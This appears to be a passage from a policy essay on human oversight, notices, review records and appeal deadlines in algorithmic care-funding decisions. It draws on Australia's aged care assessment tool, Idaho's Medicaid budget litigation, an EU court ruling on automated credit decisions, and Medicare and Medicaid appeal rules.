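The reviewer is probably in much the same position. She can formally vary the decision, but she applies the same Act and rules, so it seems she can reach a different level only by changing the answers or finding that the official misapplied the criteria. If the woman in the invented case lived in Australia, a reviewer could correct a wrong answer about getting out of bed but could not add hours for the nights the woman spends alone unless the tool already counted them.

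### What the review figures show

Federal MP David Batt, who wants the override restored, reports in *Aged care assessments from humans not AI* that people made 989 requests for review of the tool's decisions in the five months after its introduction, compared with 170 in all of 2024-25. Departmental officials confirmed the figures at a Senate estimates hearing. The Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee's *Budget Estimates 2026–27* (2026) lists the aged care session for 2 June, so the count may run to that date instead of to the end of March.

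Monthly requests rose ten- to fourteenfold, from about 14 to about 141 if the new count covers seven months, or about 198 if it covers five. Liao describes the increase as nearly sixfold, but this compares periods of different lengths. The loss of the override may not explain the whole increase, because a new Act and a new programme began on the same day and the tool attracted a lot of publicity.

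By early June the department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests, leaving 383 open. Liao reports these outcomes:

| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not accounted for | 65 | 11% |

Liao lists four outcomes, which add up to 541, and does not explain the other 65 requests. The department decided 224 requests on their merits (92 plus 132) and changed the result in 132 of them, or 59%. If the missing 65 were also decided on their merits, the overturn rate could be anywhere from 46% (132 of 289) to 68% (197 of 289).

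The 59% overturn rate is high, but it comes from people who thought their result was wrong and had the energy to say so in writing, so it can't be used as the tool's overall error rate. The department cites more than 200,000 assessments in 2024-25. At that pace, assessors would complete roughly 83,000 in five months, so the 989 requests would come from about 1.2% of people assessed, and the 132 changed decisions would be about 0.16% of the total. If the reviewers were right to make those changes, at least 132 results were wrong. The figures don't show how many others were wrong, because nobody reviewed the results of the other 98.8%.

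The figures also don't separate the tool's errors from the assessors'. If a reviewer corrects an answer that an assessor recorded wrongly, the request counts as a changed decision even though the algorithm worked correctly. But if all the answers are correct, a reviewer who can't override the tool has to affirm the level even if she thinks it is too low. Some of the 92 affirmed decisions may therefore be cases in which the older person most needed an override.

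Ageing Australia, which represents aged care providers, had collected more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. These examples show that the problem is real but give little indication of how common it is, and providers have a financial interest in higher funding levels. To estimate the error rate, experts would have to assess a random sample of applicants without seeing the tool's results.

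### The Ombudsman's findings

Shortly before the tool's launch, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) argued that agencies need to be willing to check automated decisions. The report followed a complaint by a man it calls Mr D. In April 2026 the Ombudsman announced an investigation into the aged care tool. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners welcomed the investigation and called for human oversight and accessible review.

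The Ombudsman's report, published on 26 October 2026, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes. The Ombudsman was concerned that assessors cannot change a result even when they judge it clinically inappropriate, and that the public could not tell how answers lead to results. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not followed two recommendations from the Royal Commission into Robodebt, Australia's unlawful automated welfare debt scheme. The commission had recommended giving people a route to review, a plain-language explanation and access to the rules behind the software, and having a body to audit such decisions.

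The Ombudsman said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, a departmental official had written that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both statements can be true, because experts can examine the regression equations only if they have access to them. On 6 October 2026 the department published information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use the information to reproduce results.

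The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, so the finding concerns how the department runs the system. The case for an override holds even if errors are rare, because any tool will sometimes be wrong about someone, and the mistake matters a great deal to a person who cannot get it changed.

The department answered that the 2023 trial and the 200,000 assessments from 2024-25 had shaped the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This also helps explain why Liao reported, after the Senate hearing, that the department had never trialled the algorithm before the launch. The department had tried out the questions on thousands of people, which is different from testing how the final algorithm performs when nobody can depart from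 its result.

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let assessment delegates replace the tool's result when it is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation without committing to act on it, and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

### Attempts to bring the override back

The government began to make exceptions in June 2026. On 3 June it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, which can leave a person unable to move within months, because the tool's results had repeatedly failed to reflect how urgent their cases were. It then added an escalation pathway for complex cases in which the funding level does not seem to match the person's needs. According to Liao, this pathway lets assessors change what goes into the system, but the algorithm still determines the funding. The pathway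 is therefore a better way to correct data, but it does not let assessors override the result. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called it "a sensible approach" but wanted more detail, including on how people could appeal.

The Weekly SOURCE (2026) confirmed that a rapid review of how the tool sets priorities also left out human oversight. Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, responded with a private bill to restore the override. The bill would let qualified assessors change a result if they believe the tool has underestimated a person's needs or priority, and would require decision notices to explain how officials used the tool. Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believes the algorithm got their case wrong would gain a right to reassessment.

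The Senate passed the bill, co-sponsored by the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock, on 2 July 2026, according to The Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The governing Labor party opposed it. Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the Aged Care Minister, Sam Rae, had promised that the government would devise its own form of human oversight, and that the opposition had replied that only legislation could guarantee it.

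The bill also needs the approval of the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. A Change.org petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, accuses the government of blocking it there, though a petition is weak evidence of what happens in parliament. The bill had evidently not become law by late November, since a Senate committee's interim report that month still called for immediate legislative changes to let assessors override the algorithm, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). The committee found that flawed scoring caused severe delays in care, raised costs and forced people into hospital or residential care too early. Yesil, a medical doctor, adds that an override would not fix the scoring itself.

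The government expects its own route, a review for exceptional circumstances, to begin in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, with a report due in parliament in the first half of 2027. The January route will help people whose answers were already right only if the reviewer can set a funding level directly, rather than just change the answers and run the tool again. The woman in the invented case may not qualify as exceptional, because living alone and needing help at night is common in old age.

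### The case against an override

The government's main argument is consistency. If assessors could change funding levels, two people with the same needs might receive different amounts because one had a more generous assessor. The department says its approach gives people with similar characteristics and needs the same funding. This argument is serious because differences between assessors were one reason agencies adopted such tools.

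But the tool can make results consistent only after an assessor has entered the answers. Suppose a woman can get out of bed alone on good days. One assessor might record that she can do it and another that she can't, and the algorithm would then assign different funding levels. The ban on overrides removes human judgement from the end of the process but not from the beginning, where it is harder to see. The ban may also tempt an assessor who expects the tool to assign too low a level to exaggerate an answer. An override, by contrast, leaves a record with a reason, and the department can count overrides and compare them across assessors.

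Each of the tool's 11 tests has its own error rate, and these errors compound when the tool combines the results, according to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*. That may overstate the problem, because errors in separate tests can also cancel out. The article's stronger objection is that no studies have established how well these assessments predict the services people use or what happens to them afterwards. Without such studies, the government can show that similar people get the same level, but not that the level is right for them.

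An assessor's judgement also has limits. According to Weisenberger, in *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable*, one in four people now being assessed will never meet their assessor because the assessment is done by phone. An assessor who has visited someone at home has a much better basis for disagreeing with the software than one who has only spoken to them by phone. This suggests that an override should require stated evidence, and perhaps a visit.

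The government's second reason is equity. Discretion tends to favour people who know how to use it, such as a retired lawyer or a man whose daughter is a nurse, and nobody can sway an algorithm with charm or persistence. But treating people alike is fair only if the tool measures how their needs differ. It didn't do this for people with motor neurone disease, and the government had to create a separate pathway for them. An override would have let assessors deal with such cases from the start. Without one, people with a fatal disease had to wait for the government to notice the pattern, and people with rarer conditions may never be numerous enough to get their own pathway.

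The trial data give further reason for doubt. Taylor Fry noted that in the first half of the trial, assessors made very little use of the cognition tests, including one designed for Indigenous Australians, until the department reminded them to. In its talking points, the department nevertheless rules out overrides for First Nations people and advises assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests instead. This is good advice, but it helps only if the algorithm weights the test results correctly.

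The ban moves confident people's advantage to the review stage rather than removing it. People who asked for a review and saw it through had their results changed 59% of the time, while those who didn't ask kept the level the tool gave them. An assessor with the power to override the tool could help someone who would never write to the department to ask for a review.

The government's remaining reason is that aged care funding is limited, and the department presents standardisation as a way to share it consistently and equitably. If assessors raise many people's levels, the government must spend more, make others wait longer or lower everyone's funding. The private bill makes this worry more reasonable because, as Aged Care Insite describes it, assessors could override the tool only when it had underestimated someone's needs, so overrides could only add to spending. Allowing overrides in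 both directions would add less to spending, but older people might then fear that a disagreement with the tool would reduce their care.

A limited budget justifies controlling the total cost of overrides, but not forbidding them. To take invented figures, if assessors raised the level of 3% of people and each rise cost 40% of the average funding per person, total spending would grow by 1.2%. The government could set aside a reserve for such rises and monitor how quickly assessors used it. Setting someone's level too low doesn't necessarily save money either, since the Senate committee found that the tool's failures push people into hospital and residential care, which are expensive. Some of the cost may shift from the federal government to the states, which run the public hospitals.

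The bill's right to reassessment might also make first-time applicants wait longer if everyone assessed since November 2025 could demand another assessment. About 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals, according to the ANAO. An override at the original assessment would avoid most of the added delay, because the assessor already knows the case.

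On balance, the government's reasons support supervising overrides closely much better than they support banning them. The Ombudsman's proposal seems the best starting point. It would let the official who already makes the legal decision override the tool's result, but only when that result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department already has software that prompts assessors for a reason when they override a result, and staff who monitor how often this happens.

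### Planned budgets in the disability scheme

Australia may soon face the same question about younger people. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disability. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the scheme is moving towards computer-guided tools that generate a participant's budget after an assessment of their support needs. Critics call this "robo-planning". In 2026 parliament also passed a law that changes who can enter the scheme, how it manages plans and how participants can use their funding, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *The NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026*. An individual budget can fit a person more closely than one of the aged care tool's eight levels, but the software can also get it wrong in more ways. Participants will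 need to know whether an official who disagrees with the generated budget may set a different one, or may only correct the assessment and generate the budget again.

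## What the person is told and what goes on the record

A reviewer with full power to change the 18 hours still has to know where to look for mistakes, and the person who was assessed is often the best one to tell her. The woman in the invented case knows whether she can get out of bed alone, but not what the assessor wrote down about it. If her notice gives only the new number of hours, she can say little except that it is too low. She needs to know that the agency used software, which facts about her it entered, and what would have changed the result.

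### Description, reasons and evidence

An agency can put three kinds of information in a notice. A general description covers how the system works for everybody: an assessor visits, software turns the answers into hours and an official approves them. Reasons explain this woman's result, for example that her hours fell because the assessor recorded that she now gets out of bed alone. Evidence lets her test those reasons, and would include this year's and last year's assessment forms and a note of where the assessor got the answer about the bed.

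The general description takes the agency the least work, because staff write it once, but it helps her least. If she is given reasons, she knows what to dispute. How much evidence she needs depends on what she has to prove. Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish two standards in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision.

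Huang and Grote assume that software decides alone. They set aside cases in which a human uses a recommendation, because the person affected then also has to understand what the human did with it. The nurse's signature puts the woman in that harder position, but the distinction between the triggering and overturn standards still applies to her case. Her notice should give her enough information to meet the triggering standard without help. The reviewer should be mainly responsible for meeting the overturn standard, since the reviewer can open the file, ring the care worker and send someone to the woman's home.

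Researchers often recommend a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have changed the result. A statement such as "If we had recorded that you need help getting out of bed, you would have received 25 hours" shows the person which answer to check. But many such statements are true of any one decision, and Huang and Grote warn that an organisation can pick the ones that suit it. For example, an agency could truthfully tell the person that they would have received more hours if they were blind.

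Counterfactual explanations and other standard explanations of learned models can reveal an error somewhere among similar cases, but they cannot show that the model was wrong about this person. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) show this mathematically in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They identify three kinds of evidence that, by the organisation's own standards, should reverse a decision: wrong input data, relevant facts that the model ignored, and disagreement between models that are equally well supported.

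The woman may have the first two, since a wrong answer about the bed is wrong input data and her being alone at night is a fact the rules leave out. Disagreement between models matters only for learned models, such as one that predicts how long a patient will stay in a nursing home. If developers could have trained ten equally good models and four of them would have given the patient another week, her discharge date depended partly on which model they happened to choose. Freiesleben and colleagues want organisations to disclose such disagreement and let people try out other inputs. In care, a member of staff or an advocate could try them out on the person's behalf.

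### The budget cuts in Idaho

In 2011 Idaho cut the Medicaid budgets of adults with developmental disabilities who lived in their own homes or in the community. Some of them sued in K.W. v. Armstrong. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2012) describes how the state set the budgets. An assessor interviewed each person, usually with a guardian or relative, and filled in a form of about six pages. Rule-based software then started from a standard sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For a woman called K.C. in the court papers, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, among other adjustments. The software also generated each person's budget notice.

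The state's notice described the method and came with the completed form and the spreadsheet, but it did not explain why anyone's budget had changed. The state argued that people could work this out by comparing the papers from both years. Judge B. Lynn Winmill tried this with the papers of K.S., whose budget had fallen by $8,668.41 to $34,218.66, and could not find the reason. There was no obvious change in her condition or needs, although the layout of the form had changed.

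The state's worked example shows how hard the task was. If the formula's result differed from last year's budget by more than 25%, the software used an upper or lower figure instead. The person in the example had $32,000 last year, and the formula now produced $40,800. Because that was a 28% rise, she would receive the lower figure, $24,000. She would lose a quarter of her funding even though her calculated budget had gone up, and it is hard to imagine anyone guessing why from a spreadsheet.

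Winmill refused to approve the notice. He required a brief explanation of any change in the person's circumstances that had affected the budget, and of any change to the system, including the formula. The assessor could write the first part, but officials would have to write the second because assessors did not know how the software set its amounts.

By the time of the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the state was on its third version, which had a box for the assessor to tick if she had "observed or verified" a change. An assessor who had relied entirely on somebody else's remarks could tick it without explaining anything. Winmill rejected this version too, and suggested separate boxes for "observed" and "verified", with a compulsory line on how the assessor had verified the change.

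By then the court had also learned how the state built the tool. Staff began with 3,512 records, but errors and gaps left only 733 that the statistical software could use. State employees estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of people too little. When the state still allowed people to ask for a human to review their budgets, 62% of the budgets reviewed went up. As in Australia, people with poor results had most reason to ask, but the figure still shows how much the state gave up when it abolished these reviews.

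People could still get an informal review by a programme manager. She could raise a budget only if "health and safety" required it, a phrase that no law or regulation defined, and she expected documents such as a physician's report. People she turned down did not learn why. In Huang and Grote's terms, the state asked people to meet something close to the overturn standard without telling them what it was. Winmill ordered the state to define "health and safety" and to describe the documents it wanted. He also ordered it to improve and test the tool, and to make sure each person had someone suitable to help with an appeal.

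The hardest dispute to resolve was over a booklet of roughly 20 pages in which assessors scored people's abilities. The state let people look at particular questions but not copy them, and it kept the booklet out of appeal hearings. The publisher held the copyright and feared lost sales and coached answers. Winmill accepted that these concerns were real, but assessors added up the scores by hand, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. He required access to the parts a person needed for a challenge, typically the scoring pages and worksheets, and suggested a protective order to limit their circulation.

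The replacement tool failed because of the same problem. The state had agreed in a settlement to develop a new tool. It chose one after a working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers compared three. Apparently nobody asked whether people could see the user's manual. When the lawyers requested it in 2021, the publisher refused. In 2023 a magistrate judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process, including appeals, "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process", according to the ACLU of Idaho (2023), which represents the plaintiffs. The publisher stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start again.

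The agency still had no new tool in March 2025, almost three years after its deadline, when Winmill held it in contempt. He did find that it had acted reasonably in choosing the tool it later abandoned (US District Court for the District of Idaho, *Memorandum Decision & Order*, 2025). That September, officials were still holding public sessions on how to select another (ACLU of Idaho, *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*, 2025). In the meantime, people keep the highest budget they have had since July 2011 (Idaho Department of Health and Welfare, *About the KW Lawsuit*). An agency can avoid most of this by making disclosure a condition of the contract before it buys a tool.

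### A refused phone contract in Austria

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. The company that made the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) records that the information the company sent her showed that her credit was very good. A person can therefore receive a clear explanation that contradicts what the software did.

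The Court ruled in February 2025 that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of a solely automated decision, because they cannot contest a decision they do not understand. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can see which of her data it used and how. It may be able to do this by telling her how far different data would have changed the result. Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed account of every step is enough, since most people could not follow them.

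An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted much more: the woman's data, the formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have produced the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same formula had produced over the surrounding year, so that the woman could check that the information was true.

The Court and the expert had different tasks in mind. A short explanation helps the woman decide whether to object, while the formula helps her lawyer prove that the explanation is false. In care, the agency should therefore send everyone a plain notice and keep the fuller material ready for anyone who asks, whereas Idaho had sent the spreadsheet with no explanation.

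*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on its ruling, sets out a procedure for handling trade secrets. The organisation must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law generally had.

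This protects developers better than Winmill's approach, and the authority can check whether the explanation is true. But an older person who has already lost ten hours of help a week would have to go through a dispute about documents before she could begin the one about her care. Winmill's approach suits her better, because she can see the relevant pages if she promises not to pass them on.

### A notice for the invented case

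Suppose that the tool in the invented case follows fixed rules. Last year it gave the woman seven hours a week each for getting in and out of bed, for washing and dressing, and for meals, plus five for housework and two for shopping. The agency could explain the fall from 28 hours to 18 like this:

> From 6 April we will reduce your home care from 28 hours a week to 18.
>
> We used a computer program, Care Hours version 4.2, to work out your hours. It applies fixed rules to the answers our assessor recorded when she visited you on 3 March. A nurse, R. Patel, approved the result on 9 March.
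>
> Two things have changed since last year.
>
> - You will get 7 hours less for getting in and out of bed. Last year we recorded that you needed help. This year the assessor recorded that you manage alone, because you told her you had got up by yourself that morning. She did not see you do it.
> - You will get 3 hours less for housework. On 1 January we lowered this allowance from 5 hours to 2 for everyone. We have not recorded any change in your own needs.
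>
> If you need help with getting in or out of bed, even on some days, please tell us. With last year's answer, the program would give you 25 hours.
>
> The program's rules do not cover whether anyone is with you at night. If this affects your safety, please tell us that too.
>
> You can ask for a review by phone, by letter or through any of our staff, and someone else can ask for you. You do not need to send evidence. The reviewer will be a person who took no part in this decision and who can set a different number of hours. If you ask before 6 April, you will keep your 28 hours until the review ends.
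>
> We enclose the assessor's answers from this year and last year. We will send you the scoring rules and the rest of your file free of charge if you ask.

The general description is one short paragraph, and most of the notice gives reasons. The source of the disputed answer appears beside it, so she can meet the triggering standard by saying in one phone call, "I got up by myself that morning, but I usually can't." She can also see from the figure of 25 hours that correcting this answer will not restore everything, because the agency changed the housework rule for everyone.

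The sentence about nights matters because, if the woman told the assessor that she is alone at night, she probably assumes that it counted. Only someone who knows the rules can tell her that it didn't. An agency would be most tempted to leave out this sentence, since it shows a gap in the tool.

Some people may exaggerate if they know which answers bring more hours. An agency might worry about this, much as the publisher in Idaho did, but the reviewer can check their answers with the care worker who arrives each morning. Keeping the rules secret also stops honest people from finding mistakes.

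### The review record

The reviewer needs to know what the software received, what it recommended and what the nurse did with the result. She should then leave a record from which another person could follow her reasoning. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, advises them to make sure that they can easily document and explain a decision to the person affected or to a court, tribunal or oversight body. One page is enough for the woman's case:

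| Entry | What the reviewer writes |
|---|---|
| Request | By phone on 17 March, from the woman herself |
| Tool and version | Care Hours 4.2, fixed rules in force from 1 January |
| Recommendation | 18 hours; the nurse approved it without changes on 9 March |
| Disputed data and sources | Bed: "manages alone", from the woman's remark on 3 March. The care worker's daily log shows hands-on help on 9 of the previous 14 mornings. Nights: alone, with two falls since January; the tool has no question about this |
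| Reviewer's own finding | Needs help out of bed on most mornings and a short visit late in the evening |
| Reasons for agreeing | Washing, dressing, meals and shopping match the care worker's log. The housework rule was new but the tool applied it correctly |
| Reasons for disagreeing | Bed: the answer was wrong, so correct it (7 hours more). Nights: the rules leave out a real risk, so override (15 minutes a day, or 1¾ hours more) |
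| Outcome | 26¾ hours a week |
| Time spent | 2 hours 40 minutes: file 50, phone calls 30, home visit 80 |
| Reviewer and date | M. Osei, no part in the original decision, 27 March |

An agency may change its rules between two assessments, as this one did, so nobody can run the same answers through the same rules without knowing which version was used. Australia, for example, has published its aged care algorithm, but this helps an individual only if she also knows which version and which answers produced her level.

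Reasons for agreeing are easy to overlook. If a form requires reasons only for disagreement, a tired reviewer can finish sooner by agreeing, and a later tribunal cannot tell whether the reviewer examined the answers or merely accepted them.

The time spent is weaker evidence, because a reviewer can leave a file open over lunch and an experienced nurse may settle a simple case quickly. Very short times are still informative. If the record showed that the nurse had approved the 18 hours after nine seconds, the woman could show that no human had taken a meaningful part in the decision, which her notice concealed. Recording the correction separately from the override also lets the agency later search its records for other people wrongly assessed under the same rule.

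### When the record is wrong

A complete form does not help if the reviewer trusts a false entry in it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated such a case in Australia's immigration system. Mr D had applied for protection with his family. One division of a tribunal decided in his favour and sent his application back to the Department of Home Affairs for a fresh decision. Another division, dealing with his wife's case, then noted that it had no jurisdiction over him because the first had already decided his case. Staff entered only that it had no jurisdiction. The software treated this as a sign that he had never made a valid application for review, and in October 2023 it automatically and unlawfully cancelled the visa that let him stay in the meantime.

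His lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision. Staff told Mr D to apply for a new visa, then rejected two applications, the second because nobody had revoked the cancellation. When he complained, they said that they could not review a decision once made and that he should stop complaining about it. His employer had suspended him, and the family had no income for more than two months before a third application succeeded. The department later accepted all the Ombudsman's recommendations, which included apologies, information about compensation and a review of its safeguards.

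A better notice would have helped Mr D only a little. He already had a document that met the overturn standard, and the department held a copy, but no official was willing to read it. The review record should therefore name the original document behind each disputed entry and state whether the reviewer opened it. The same thing could easily happen in care. If a hospital's file contains the words "discharged from physiotherapy", software may count the patient as recovered, even though the therapist stopped treatment because the patient was too frail to benefit.

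AI-written notes make such errors harder to catch. Some software records an assessor's conversation and drafts the case notes, which saves typing and lets the assessor look at the person instead of a screen. But a language model can drop a qualification or add something that nobody said. Suppose the woman says, "I got up by myself this morning, but on Tuesday my neighbour had to lift me," the draft reads "gets up independently", and the assessor, busy with her next visit, approves it. The Ombudsman's guide counts tools that summarise information or automate part of the fact-finding as automated systems, even if a human makes the decision.

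She then answers the question about the bed from her notes, and the tool recommends 18 hours. A reviewer who compares the answer with the notes will find that they match, because she took the answer from the notes. In Mr D's case there was a correct document that somebody could open, but here the false sentence is in the notes themselves, which look like the original record.

The reviewer therefore needs a source that is not based on the draft. This could be the recording, the care worker's log (if the same software did not write it) or, most simply, the woman herself. Agencies should mark notes that software drafted, keep the draft alongside the assessor's edits, and send the woman the notes with the decision. They could also keep the recording until her deadline to request a review has passed. The recording may include visitors or intimate details, so to protect privacy she should be able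 to refuse to be recorded and have the assessor take notes by hand.

Asking people to confirm their answers is a weaker safeguard. In Idaho, the person or someone close to them signed a statement that the answers were true. A signature at the end of a visit does not cover notes that software finishes afterwards, and a tired 82-year-old may sign whatever the assessor gives her.

### What the paperwork costs

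Idaho told the court in 2012 that explaining budget changes would take two more analysts, at $131,600 a year, and that upgrading its database could cost millions. A former assessor replied that listing the changes and the reasons for them would take 30 minutes or less per person. The programme had about 3,600 participants, so half an hour for each would come to 1,800 hours a year, or slightly more than one full-time post, compared with the two in Idaho's estimate. The real figure would be lower, because some people's answers do not change.

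Even the two analysts would have cost only about $37 per participant. In 2016 Winmill ordered the state to pay $400,234.26 towards the plaintiffs' legal fees, enough to pay for both analysts for three years.

The burden on care staff is a more serious objection than the burden on the budget. An assessor who sees three people a day would spend up to an hour and a half on explanations, and some of that time would come out of her visits. Hurried visits produce the kind of wrong answers that the notice is supposed to expose. Agencies should let software fill in whatever it already holds, such as both years' answers, the version and the recommendation. The assessor would add only the source of any changed answer, and only when the change reduces someone's care.

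Review records take much less time in total, because few people ask for a review. At the Australian rate of about 1.2% of people assessed, an agency that makes 10,000 decisions a year would fill in about 120 records. At 15 minutes each, they would take about 30 hours. Clearer notices would probably bring more requests, but recording ten times as many would still take only about 300 hours. The reviews themselves would take far longer than the records.

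Staff under pressure may also start pasting the same sentence into every notice. "The assessor verified an improvement in your mobility" fits thousands of people without giving them anything to dispute. Adding more boxes to the notice will not prevent this, as Idaho's third notice showed. A supervisor could read a few notices each month and send back any that would make as much sense with another person's name at the top.

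## Deadlines, and what happens to care while a review is pending

The woman in the invented case asked for her review on 17 March and had an answer on 27 March, ten days before the cut was due. Most legal deadlines for home care disputes are much longer. A reviewer who took 90 days, as Medicaid and Australian law both allow, would reach the same answer in mid-June, after she had spent ten weeks on the reduced 18 hours of care.

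### Four clocks

Her wait depends on four time limits. The first is for requesting the review. The second is for the agency to acknowledge her request, because without an acknowledgement she cannot tell whether her letter was lost or the review is slow. The third is for making the decision. There should also be a fourth for putting it into effect, because a reviewer can award 26¾ hours of care long before a care worker arrives to provide them.

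The American limits in the table come from federal regulations, as given in eCFR's *Procedures and Beneficiary Rights for Expedited Determinations and Reconsiderations* for traditional Medicare, eCFR's *Procedures* for Medicaid hearings, and CustomsMobile's *Requirements Applicable to Certain Integrated Dual Eligible Special Needs Plans*, an unofficial copy of the rules for Medicare Advantage. The 65-day limit comes from CMS's *Reconsideration by the Medicare Advantage (Part C) Health Plan*.

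| Route | Ask | Acknowledge | Decide | Put into effect | If the decision is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Medicare, fast appeal when nursing home or home health cover ends | By noon the day after the notice | Provider sends detailed reasons the same day | 72 hours, then 72 more for a second review | Cover continues | Provider may have to pay for a delay it caused; after a late second review, the patient may go to a judge if the sum is large enough |
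| Medicare Advantage, fast appeal when the same cover ends | By noon the day after the notice | Insurer sends detailed reasons the same day | End of the working day after the reviewer has the records | Cover continues | Insurer pays for a delay it caused |
| Medicare Advantage, expedited | 65 days | None set | 72 hours | Within the same 72 hours, or 72 hours after an independent reviewer reverses the insurer | File goes to the independent reviewer within 24 hours |
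| Medicare Advantage, standard (care not yet received) | 65 days | None set | 30 days | Within the same 30 days; after an independent reversal, 72 hours to authorise the care or 14 days to provide it | File goes to the independent reviewer |
| Medicaid hearing | Up to 90 days, as the state decides | None set | Ordinarily 90 days; 3 working days for urgent disputes about services | "Promptly", with backdated payments | Agency records the reason |
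| GDPR (EU) | No limit | None set | One month, plus two for complex or numerous requests | None set | Person may complain to the regulator or go to court |
| Australian aged care | 28 days | 14 days | 90 days | None set | The original decision stands, and the person may go to the tribunal |

Medicare Advantage insurers can extend the expedited and standard deadlines by up to 14 days, for example to get medical evidence from a doctor outside their network. The GDPR gives an organisation a month to tell the person what it has done about her request, but doesn't guarantee that she will have her care back by then.

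Patients are better off when the reviewer has to decide quickly but they have longer to request the review. If a nursing home tells a patient on Monday afternoon that her Medicare cover will end on Wednesday, the minimum notice, she must contact the reviewer by noon on Tuesday. The home has to give her its detailed reasons only after she does. In traditional Medicare, the reviewer then has until noon on Friday to decide. According to *New NOMNC and DENC Notices Effective January 1*, Medicare Advantage members have been able to use the fast appeal since January 2025 even if they ask late or have already stopped the service. But the reviewer's deadline and the protection against bills do not apply to late requests.

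The fast appeal in traditional Medicare covers only the end of a service. The regulation expressly excludes reductions, so a patient whose visits fell from five a week to one could not use it. To use the fast appeal, a patient treated at home also needs a physician to certify that stopping the service may put her health at significant risk.

### The origin of continued care

In the 1960s, New York City could stop a family's welfare payments before holding a full hearing. The family could object in writing beforehand but could not speak in person to the official who decided. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the US Supreme Court held that this violated the constitutional right to due process. Justice William Brennan wrote that stopping aid during a dispute could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". The city therefore had to notify families of its reasons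 and give them a hearing with an impartial official before it stopped payments.

Brennan accepted that some people would receive money they were not entitled to, but he thought the city could limit the cost by holding hearings promptly. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, feared that officials who could not stop payments quickly would investigate new applicants for longer before paying them. His objection still partly applies to home care, where an agency that expects to fund every disputed hour for months may become more cautious about awarding hours.

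Medicaid applies the same principle to services. According to the eCFR, the agency normally sends notice at least ten days before a cut, and if the person requests a hearing before the cut takes effect, the agency may not reduce services until the hearing is decided. In the invented case, she would have to ask before 6 April. If she asked within ten days after that date, the state could restore her hours but would not normally have to, unless it had failed to send the advance notice.

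The agency may still reduce services before the decision if the hearing official finds that the dispute is only about law or policy. The woman would keep her hours because she also disputes a fact.

The larger risk is that, if she loses, the state may recover the cost of services it provided only because she had asked for a hearing. At a hypothetical $30 an hour, ten extra hours a week for ten weeks would cost $3,000, an alarming sum for anyone poor enough to qualify for Medicaid. States have some reason to keep this power, since without it anybody could gain weeks of care by filing a hopeless appeal. But people who appeal in good faith face the same risk, and the state can reduce its own losses by deciding sooner.

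### Why Medicare and insurers differ

The Supreme Court limited Goldberg six years later in Mathews v. Eldridge, which concerned disability benefits. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including cost. It concluded that a full hearing could wait until after the payments stopped, partly because disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need. Medicare doesn't depend on financial need either, but the reasoning is less convincing for a patient who cannot walk to the bathroom, because she may have savings and still be unable to arrange a nurse within days.

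Medicare's fast appeal protects patients mainly through its speed. In the Monday example, the nursing home may not bill the patient while the review is pending, but her cover still ends on Wednesday unless she wins. If she loses on Friday, she may owe the home for the days since Wednesday. The insurer CarePartners of Connecticut uses a standard notice to warn members that neither Medicare nor their plan will pay for services after the end date if the reviewer upholds that date.

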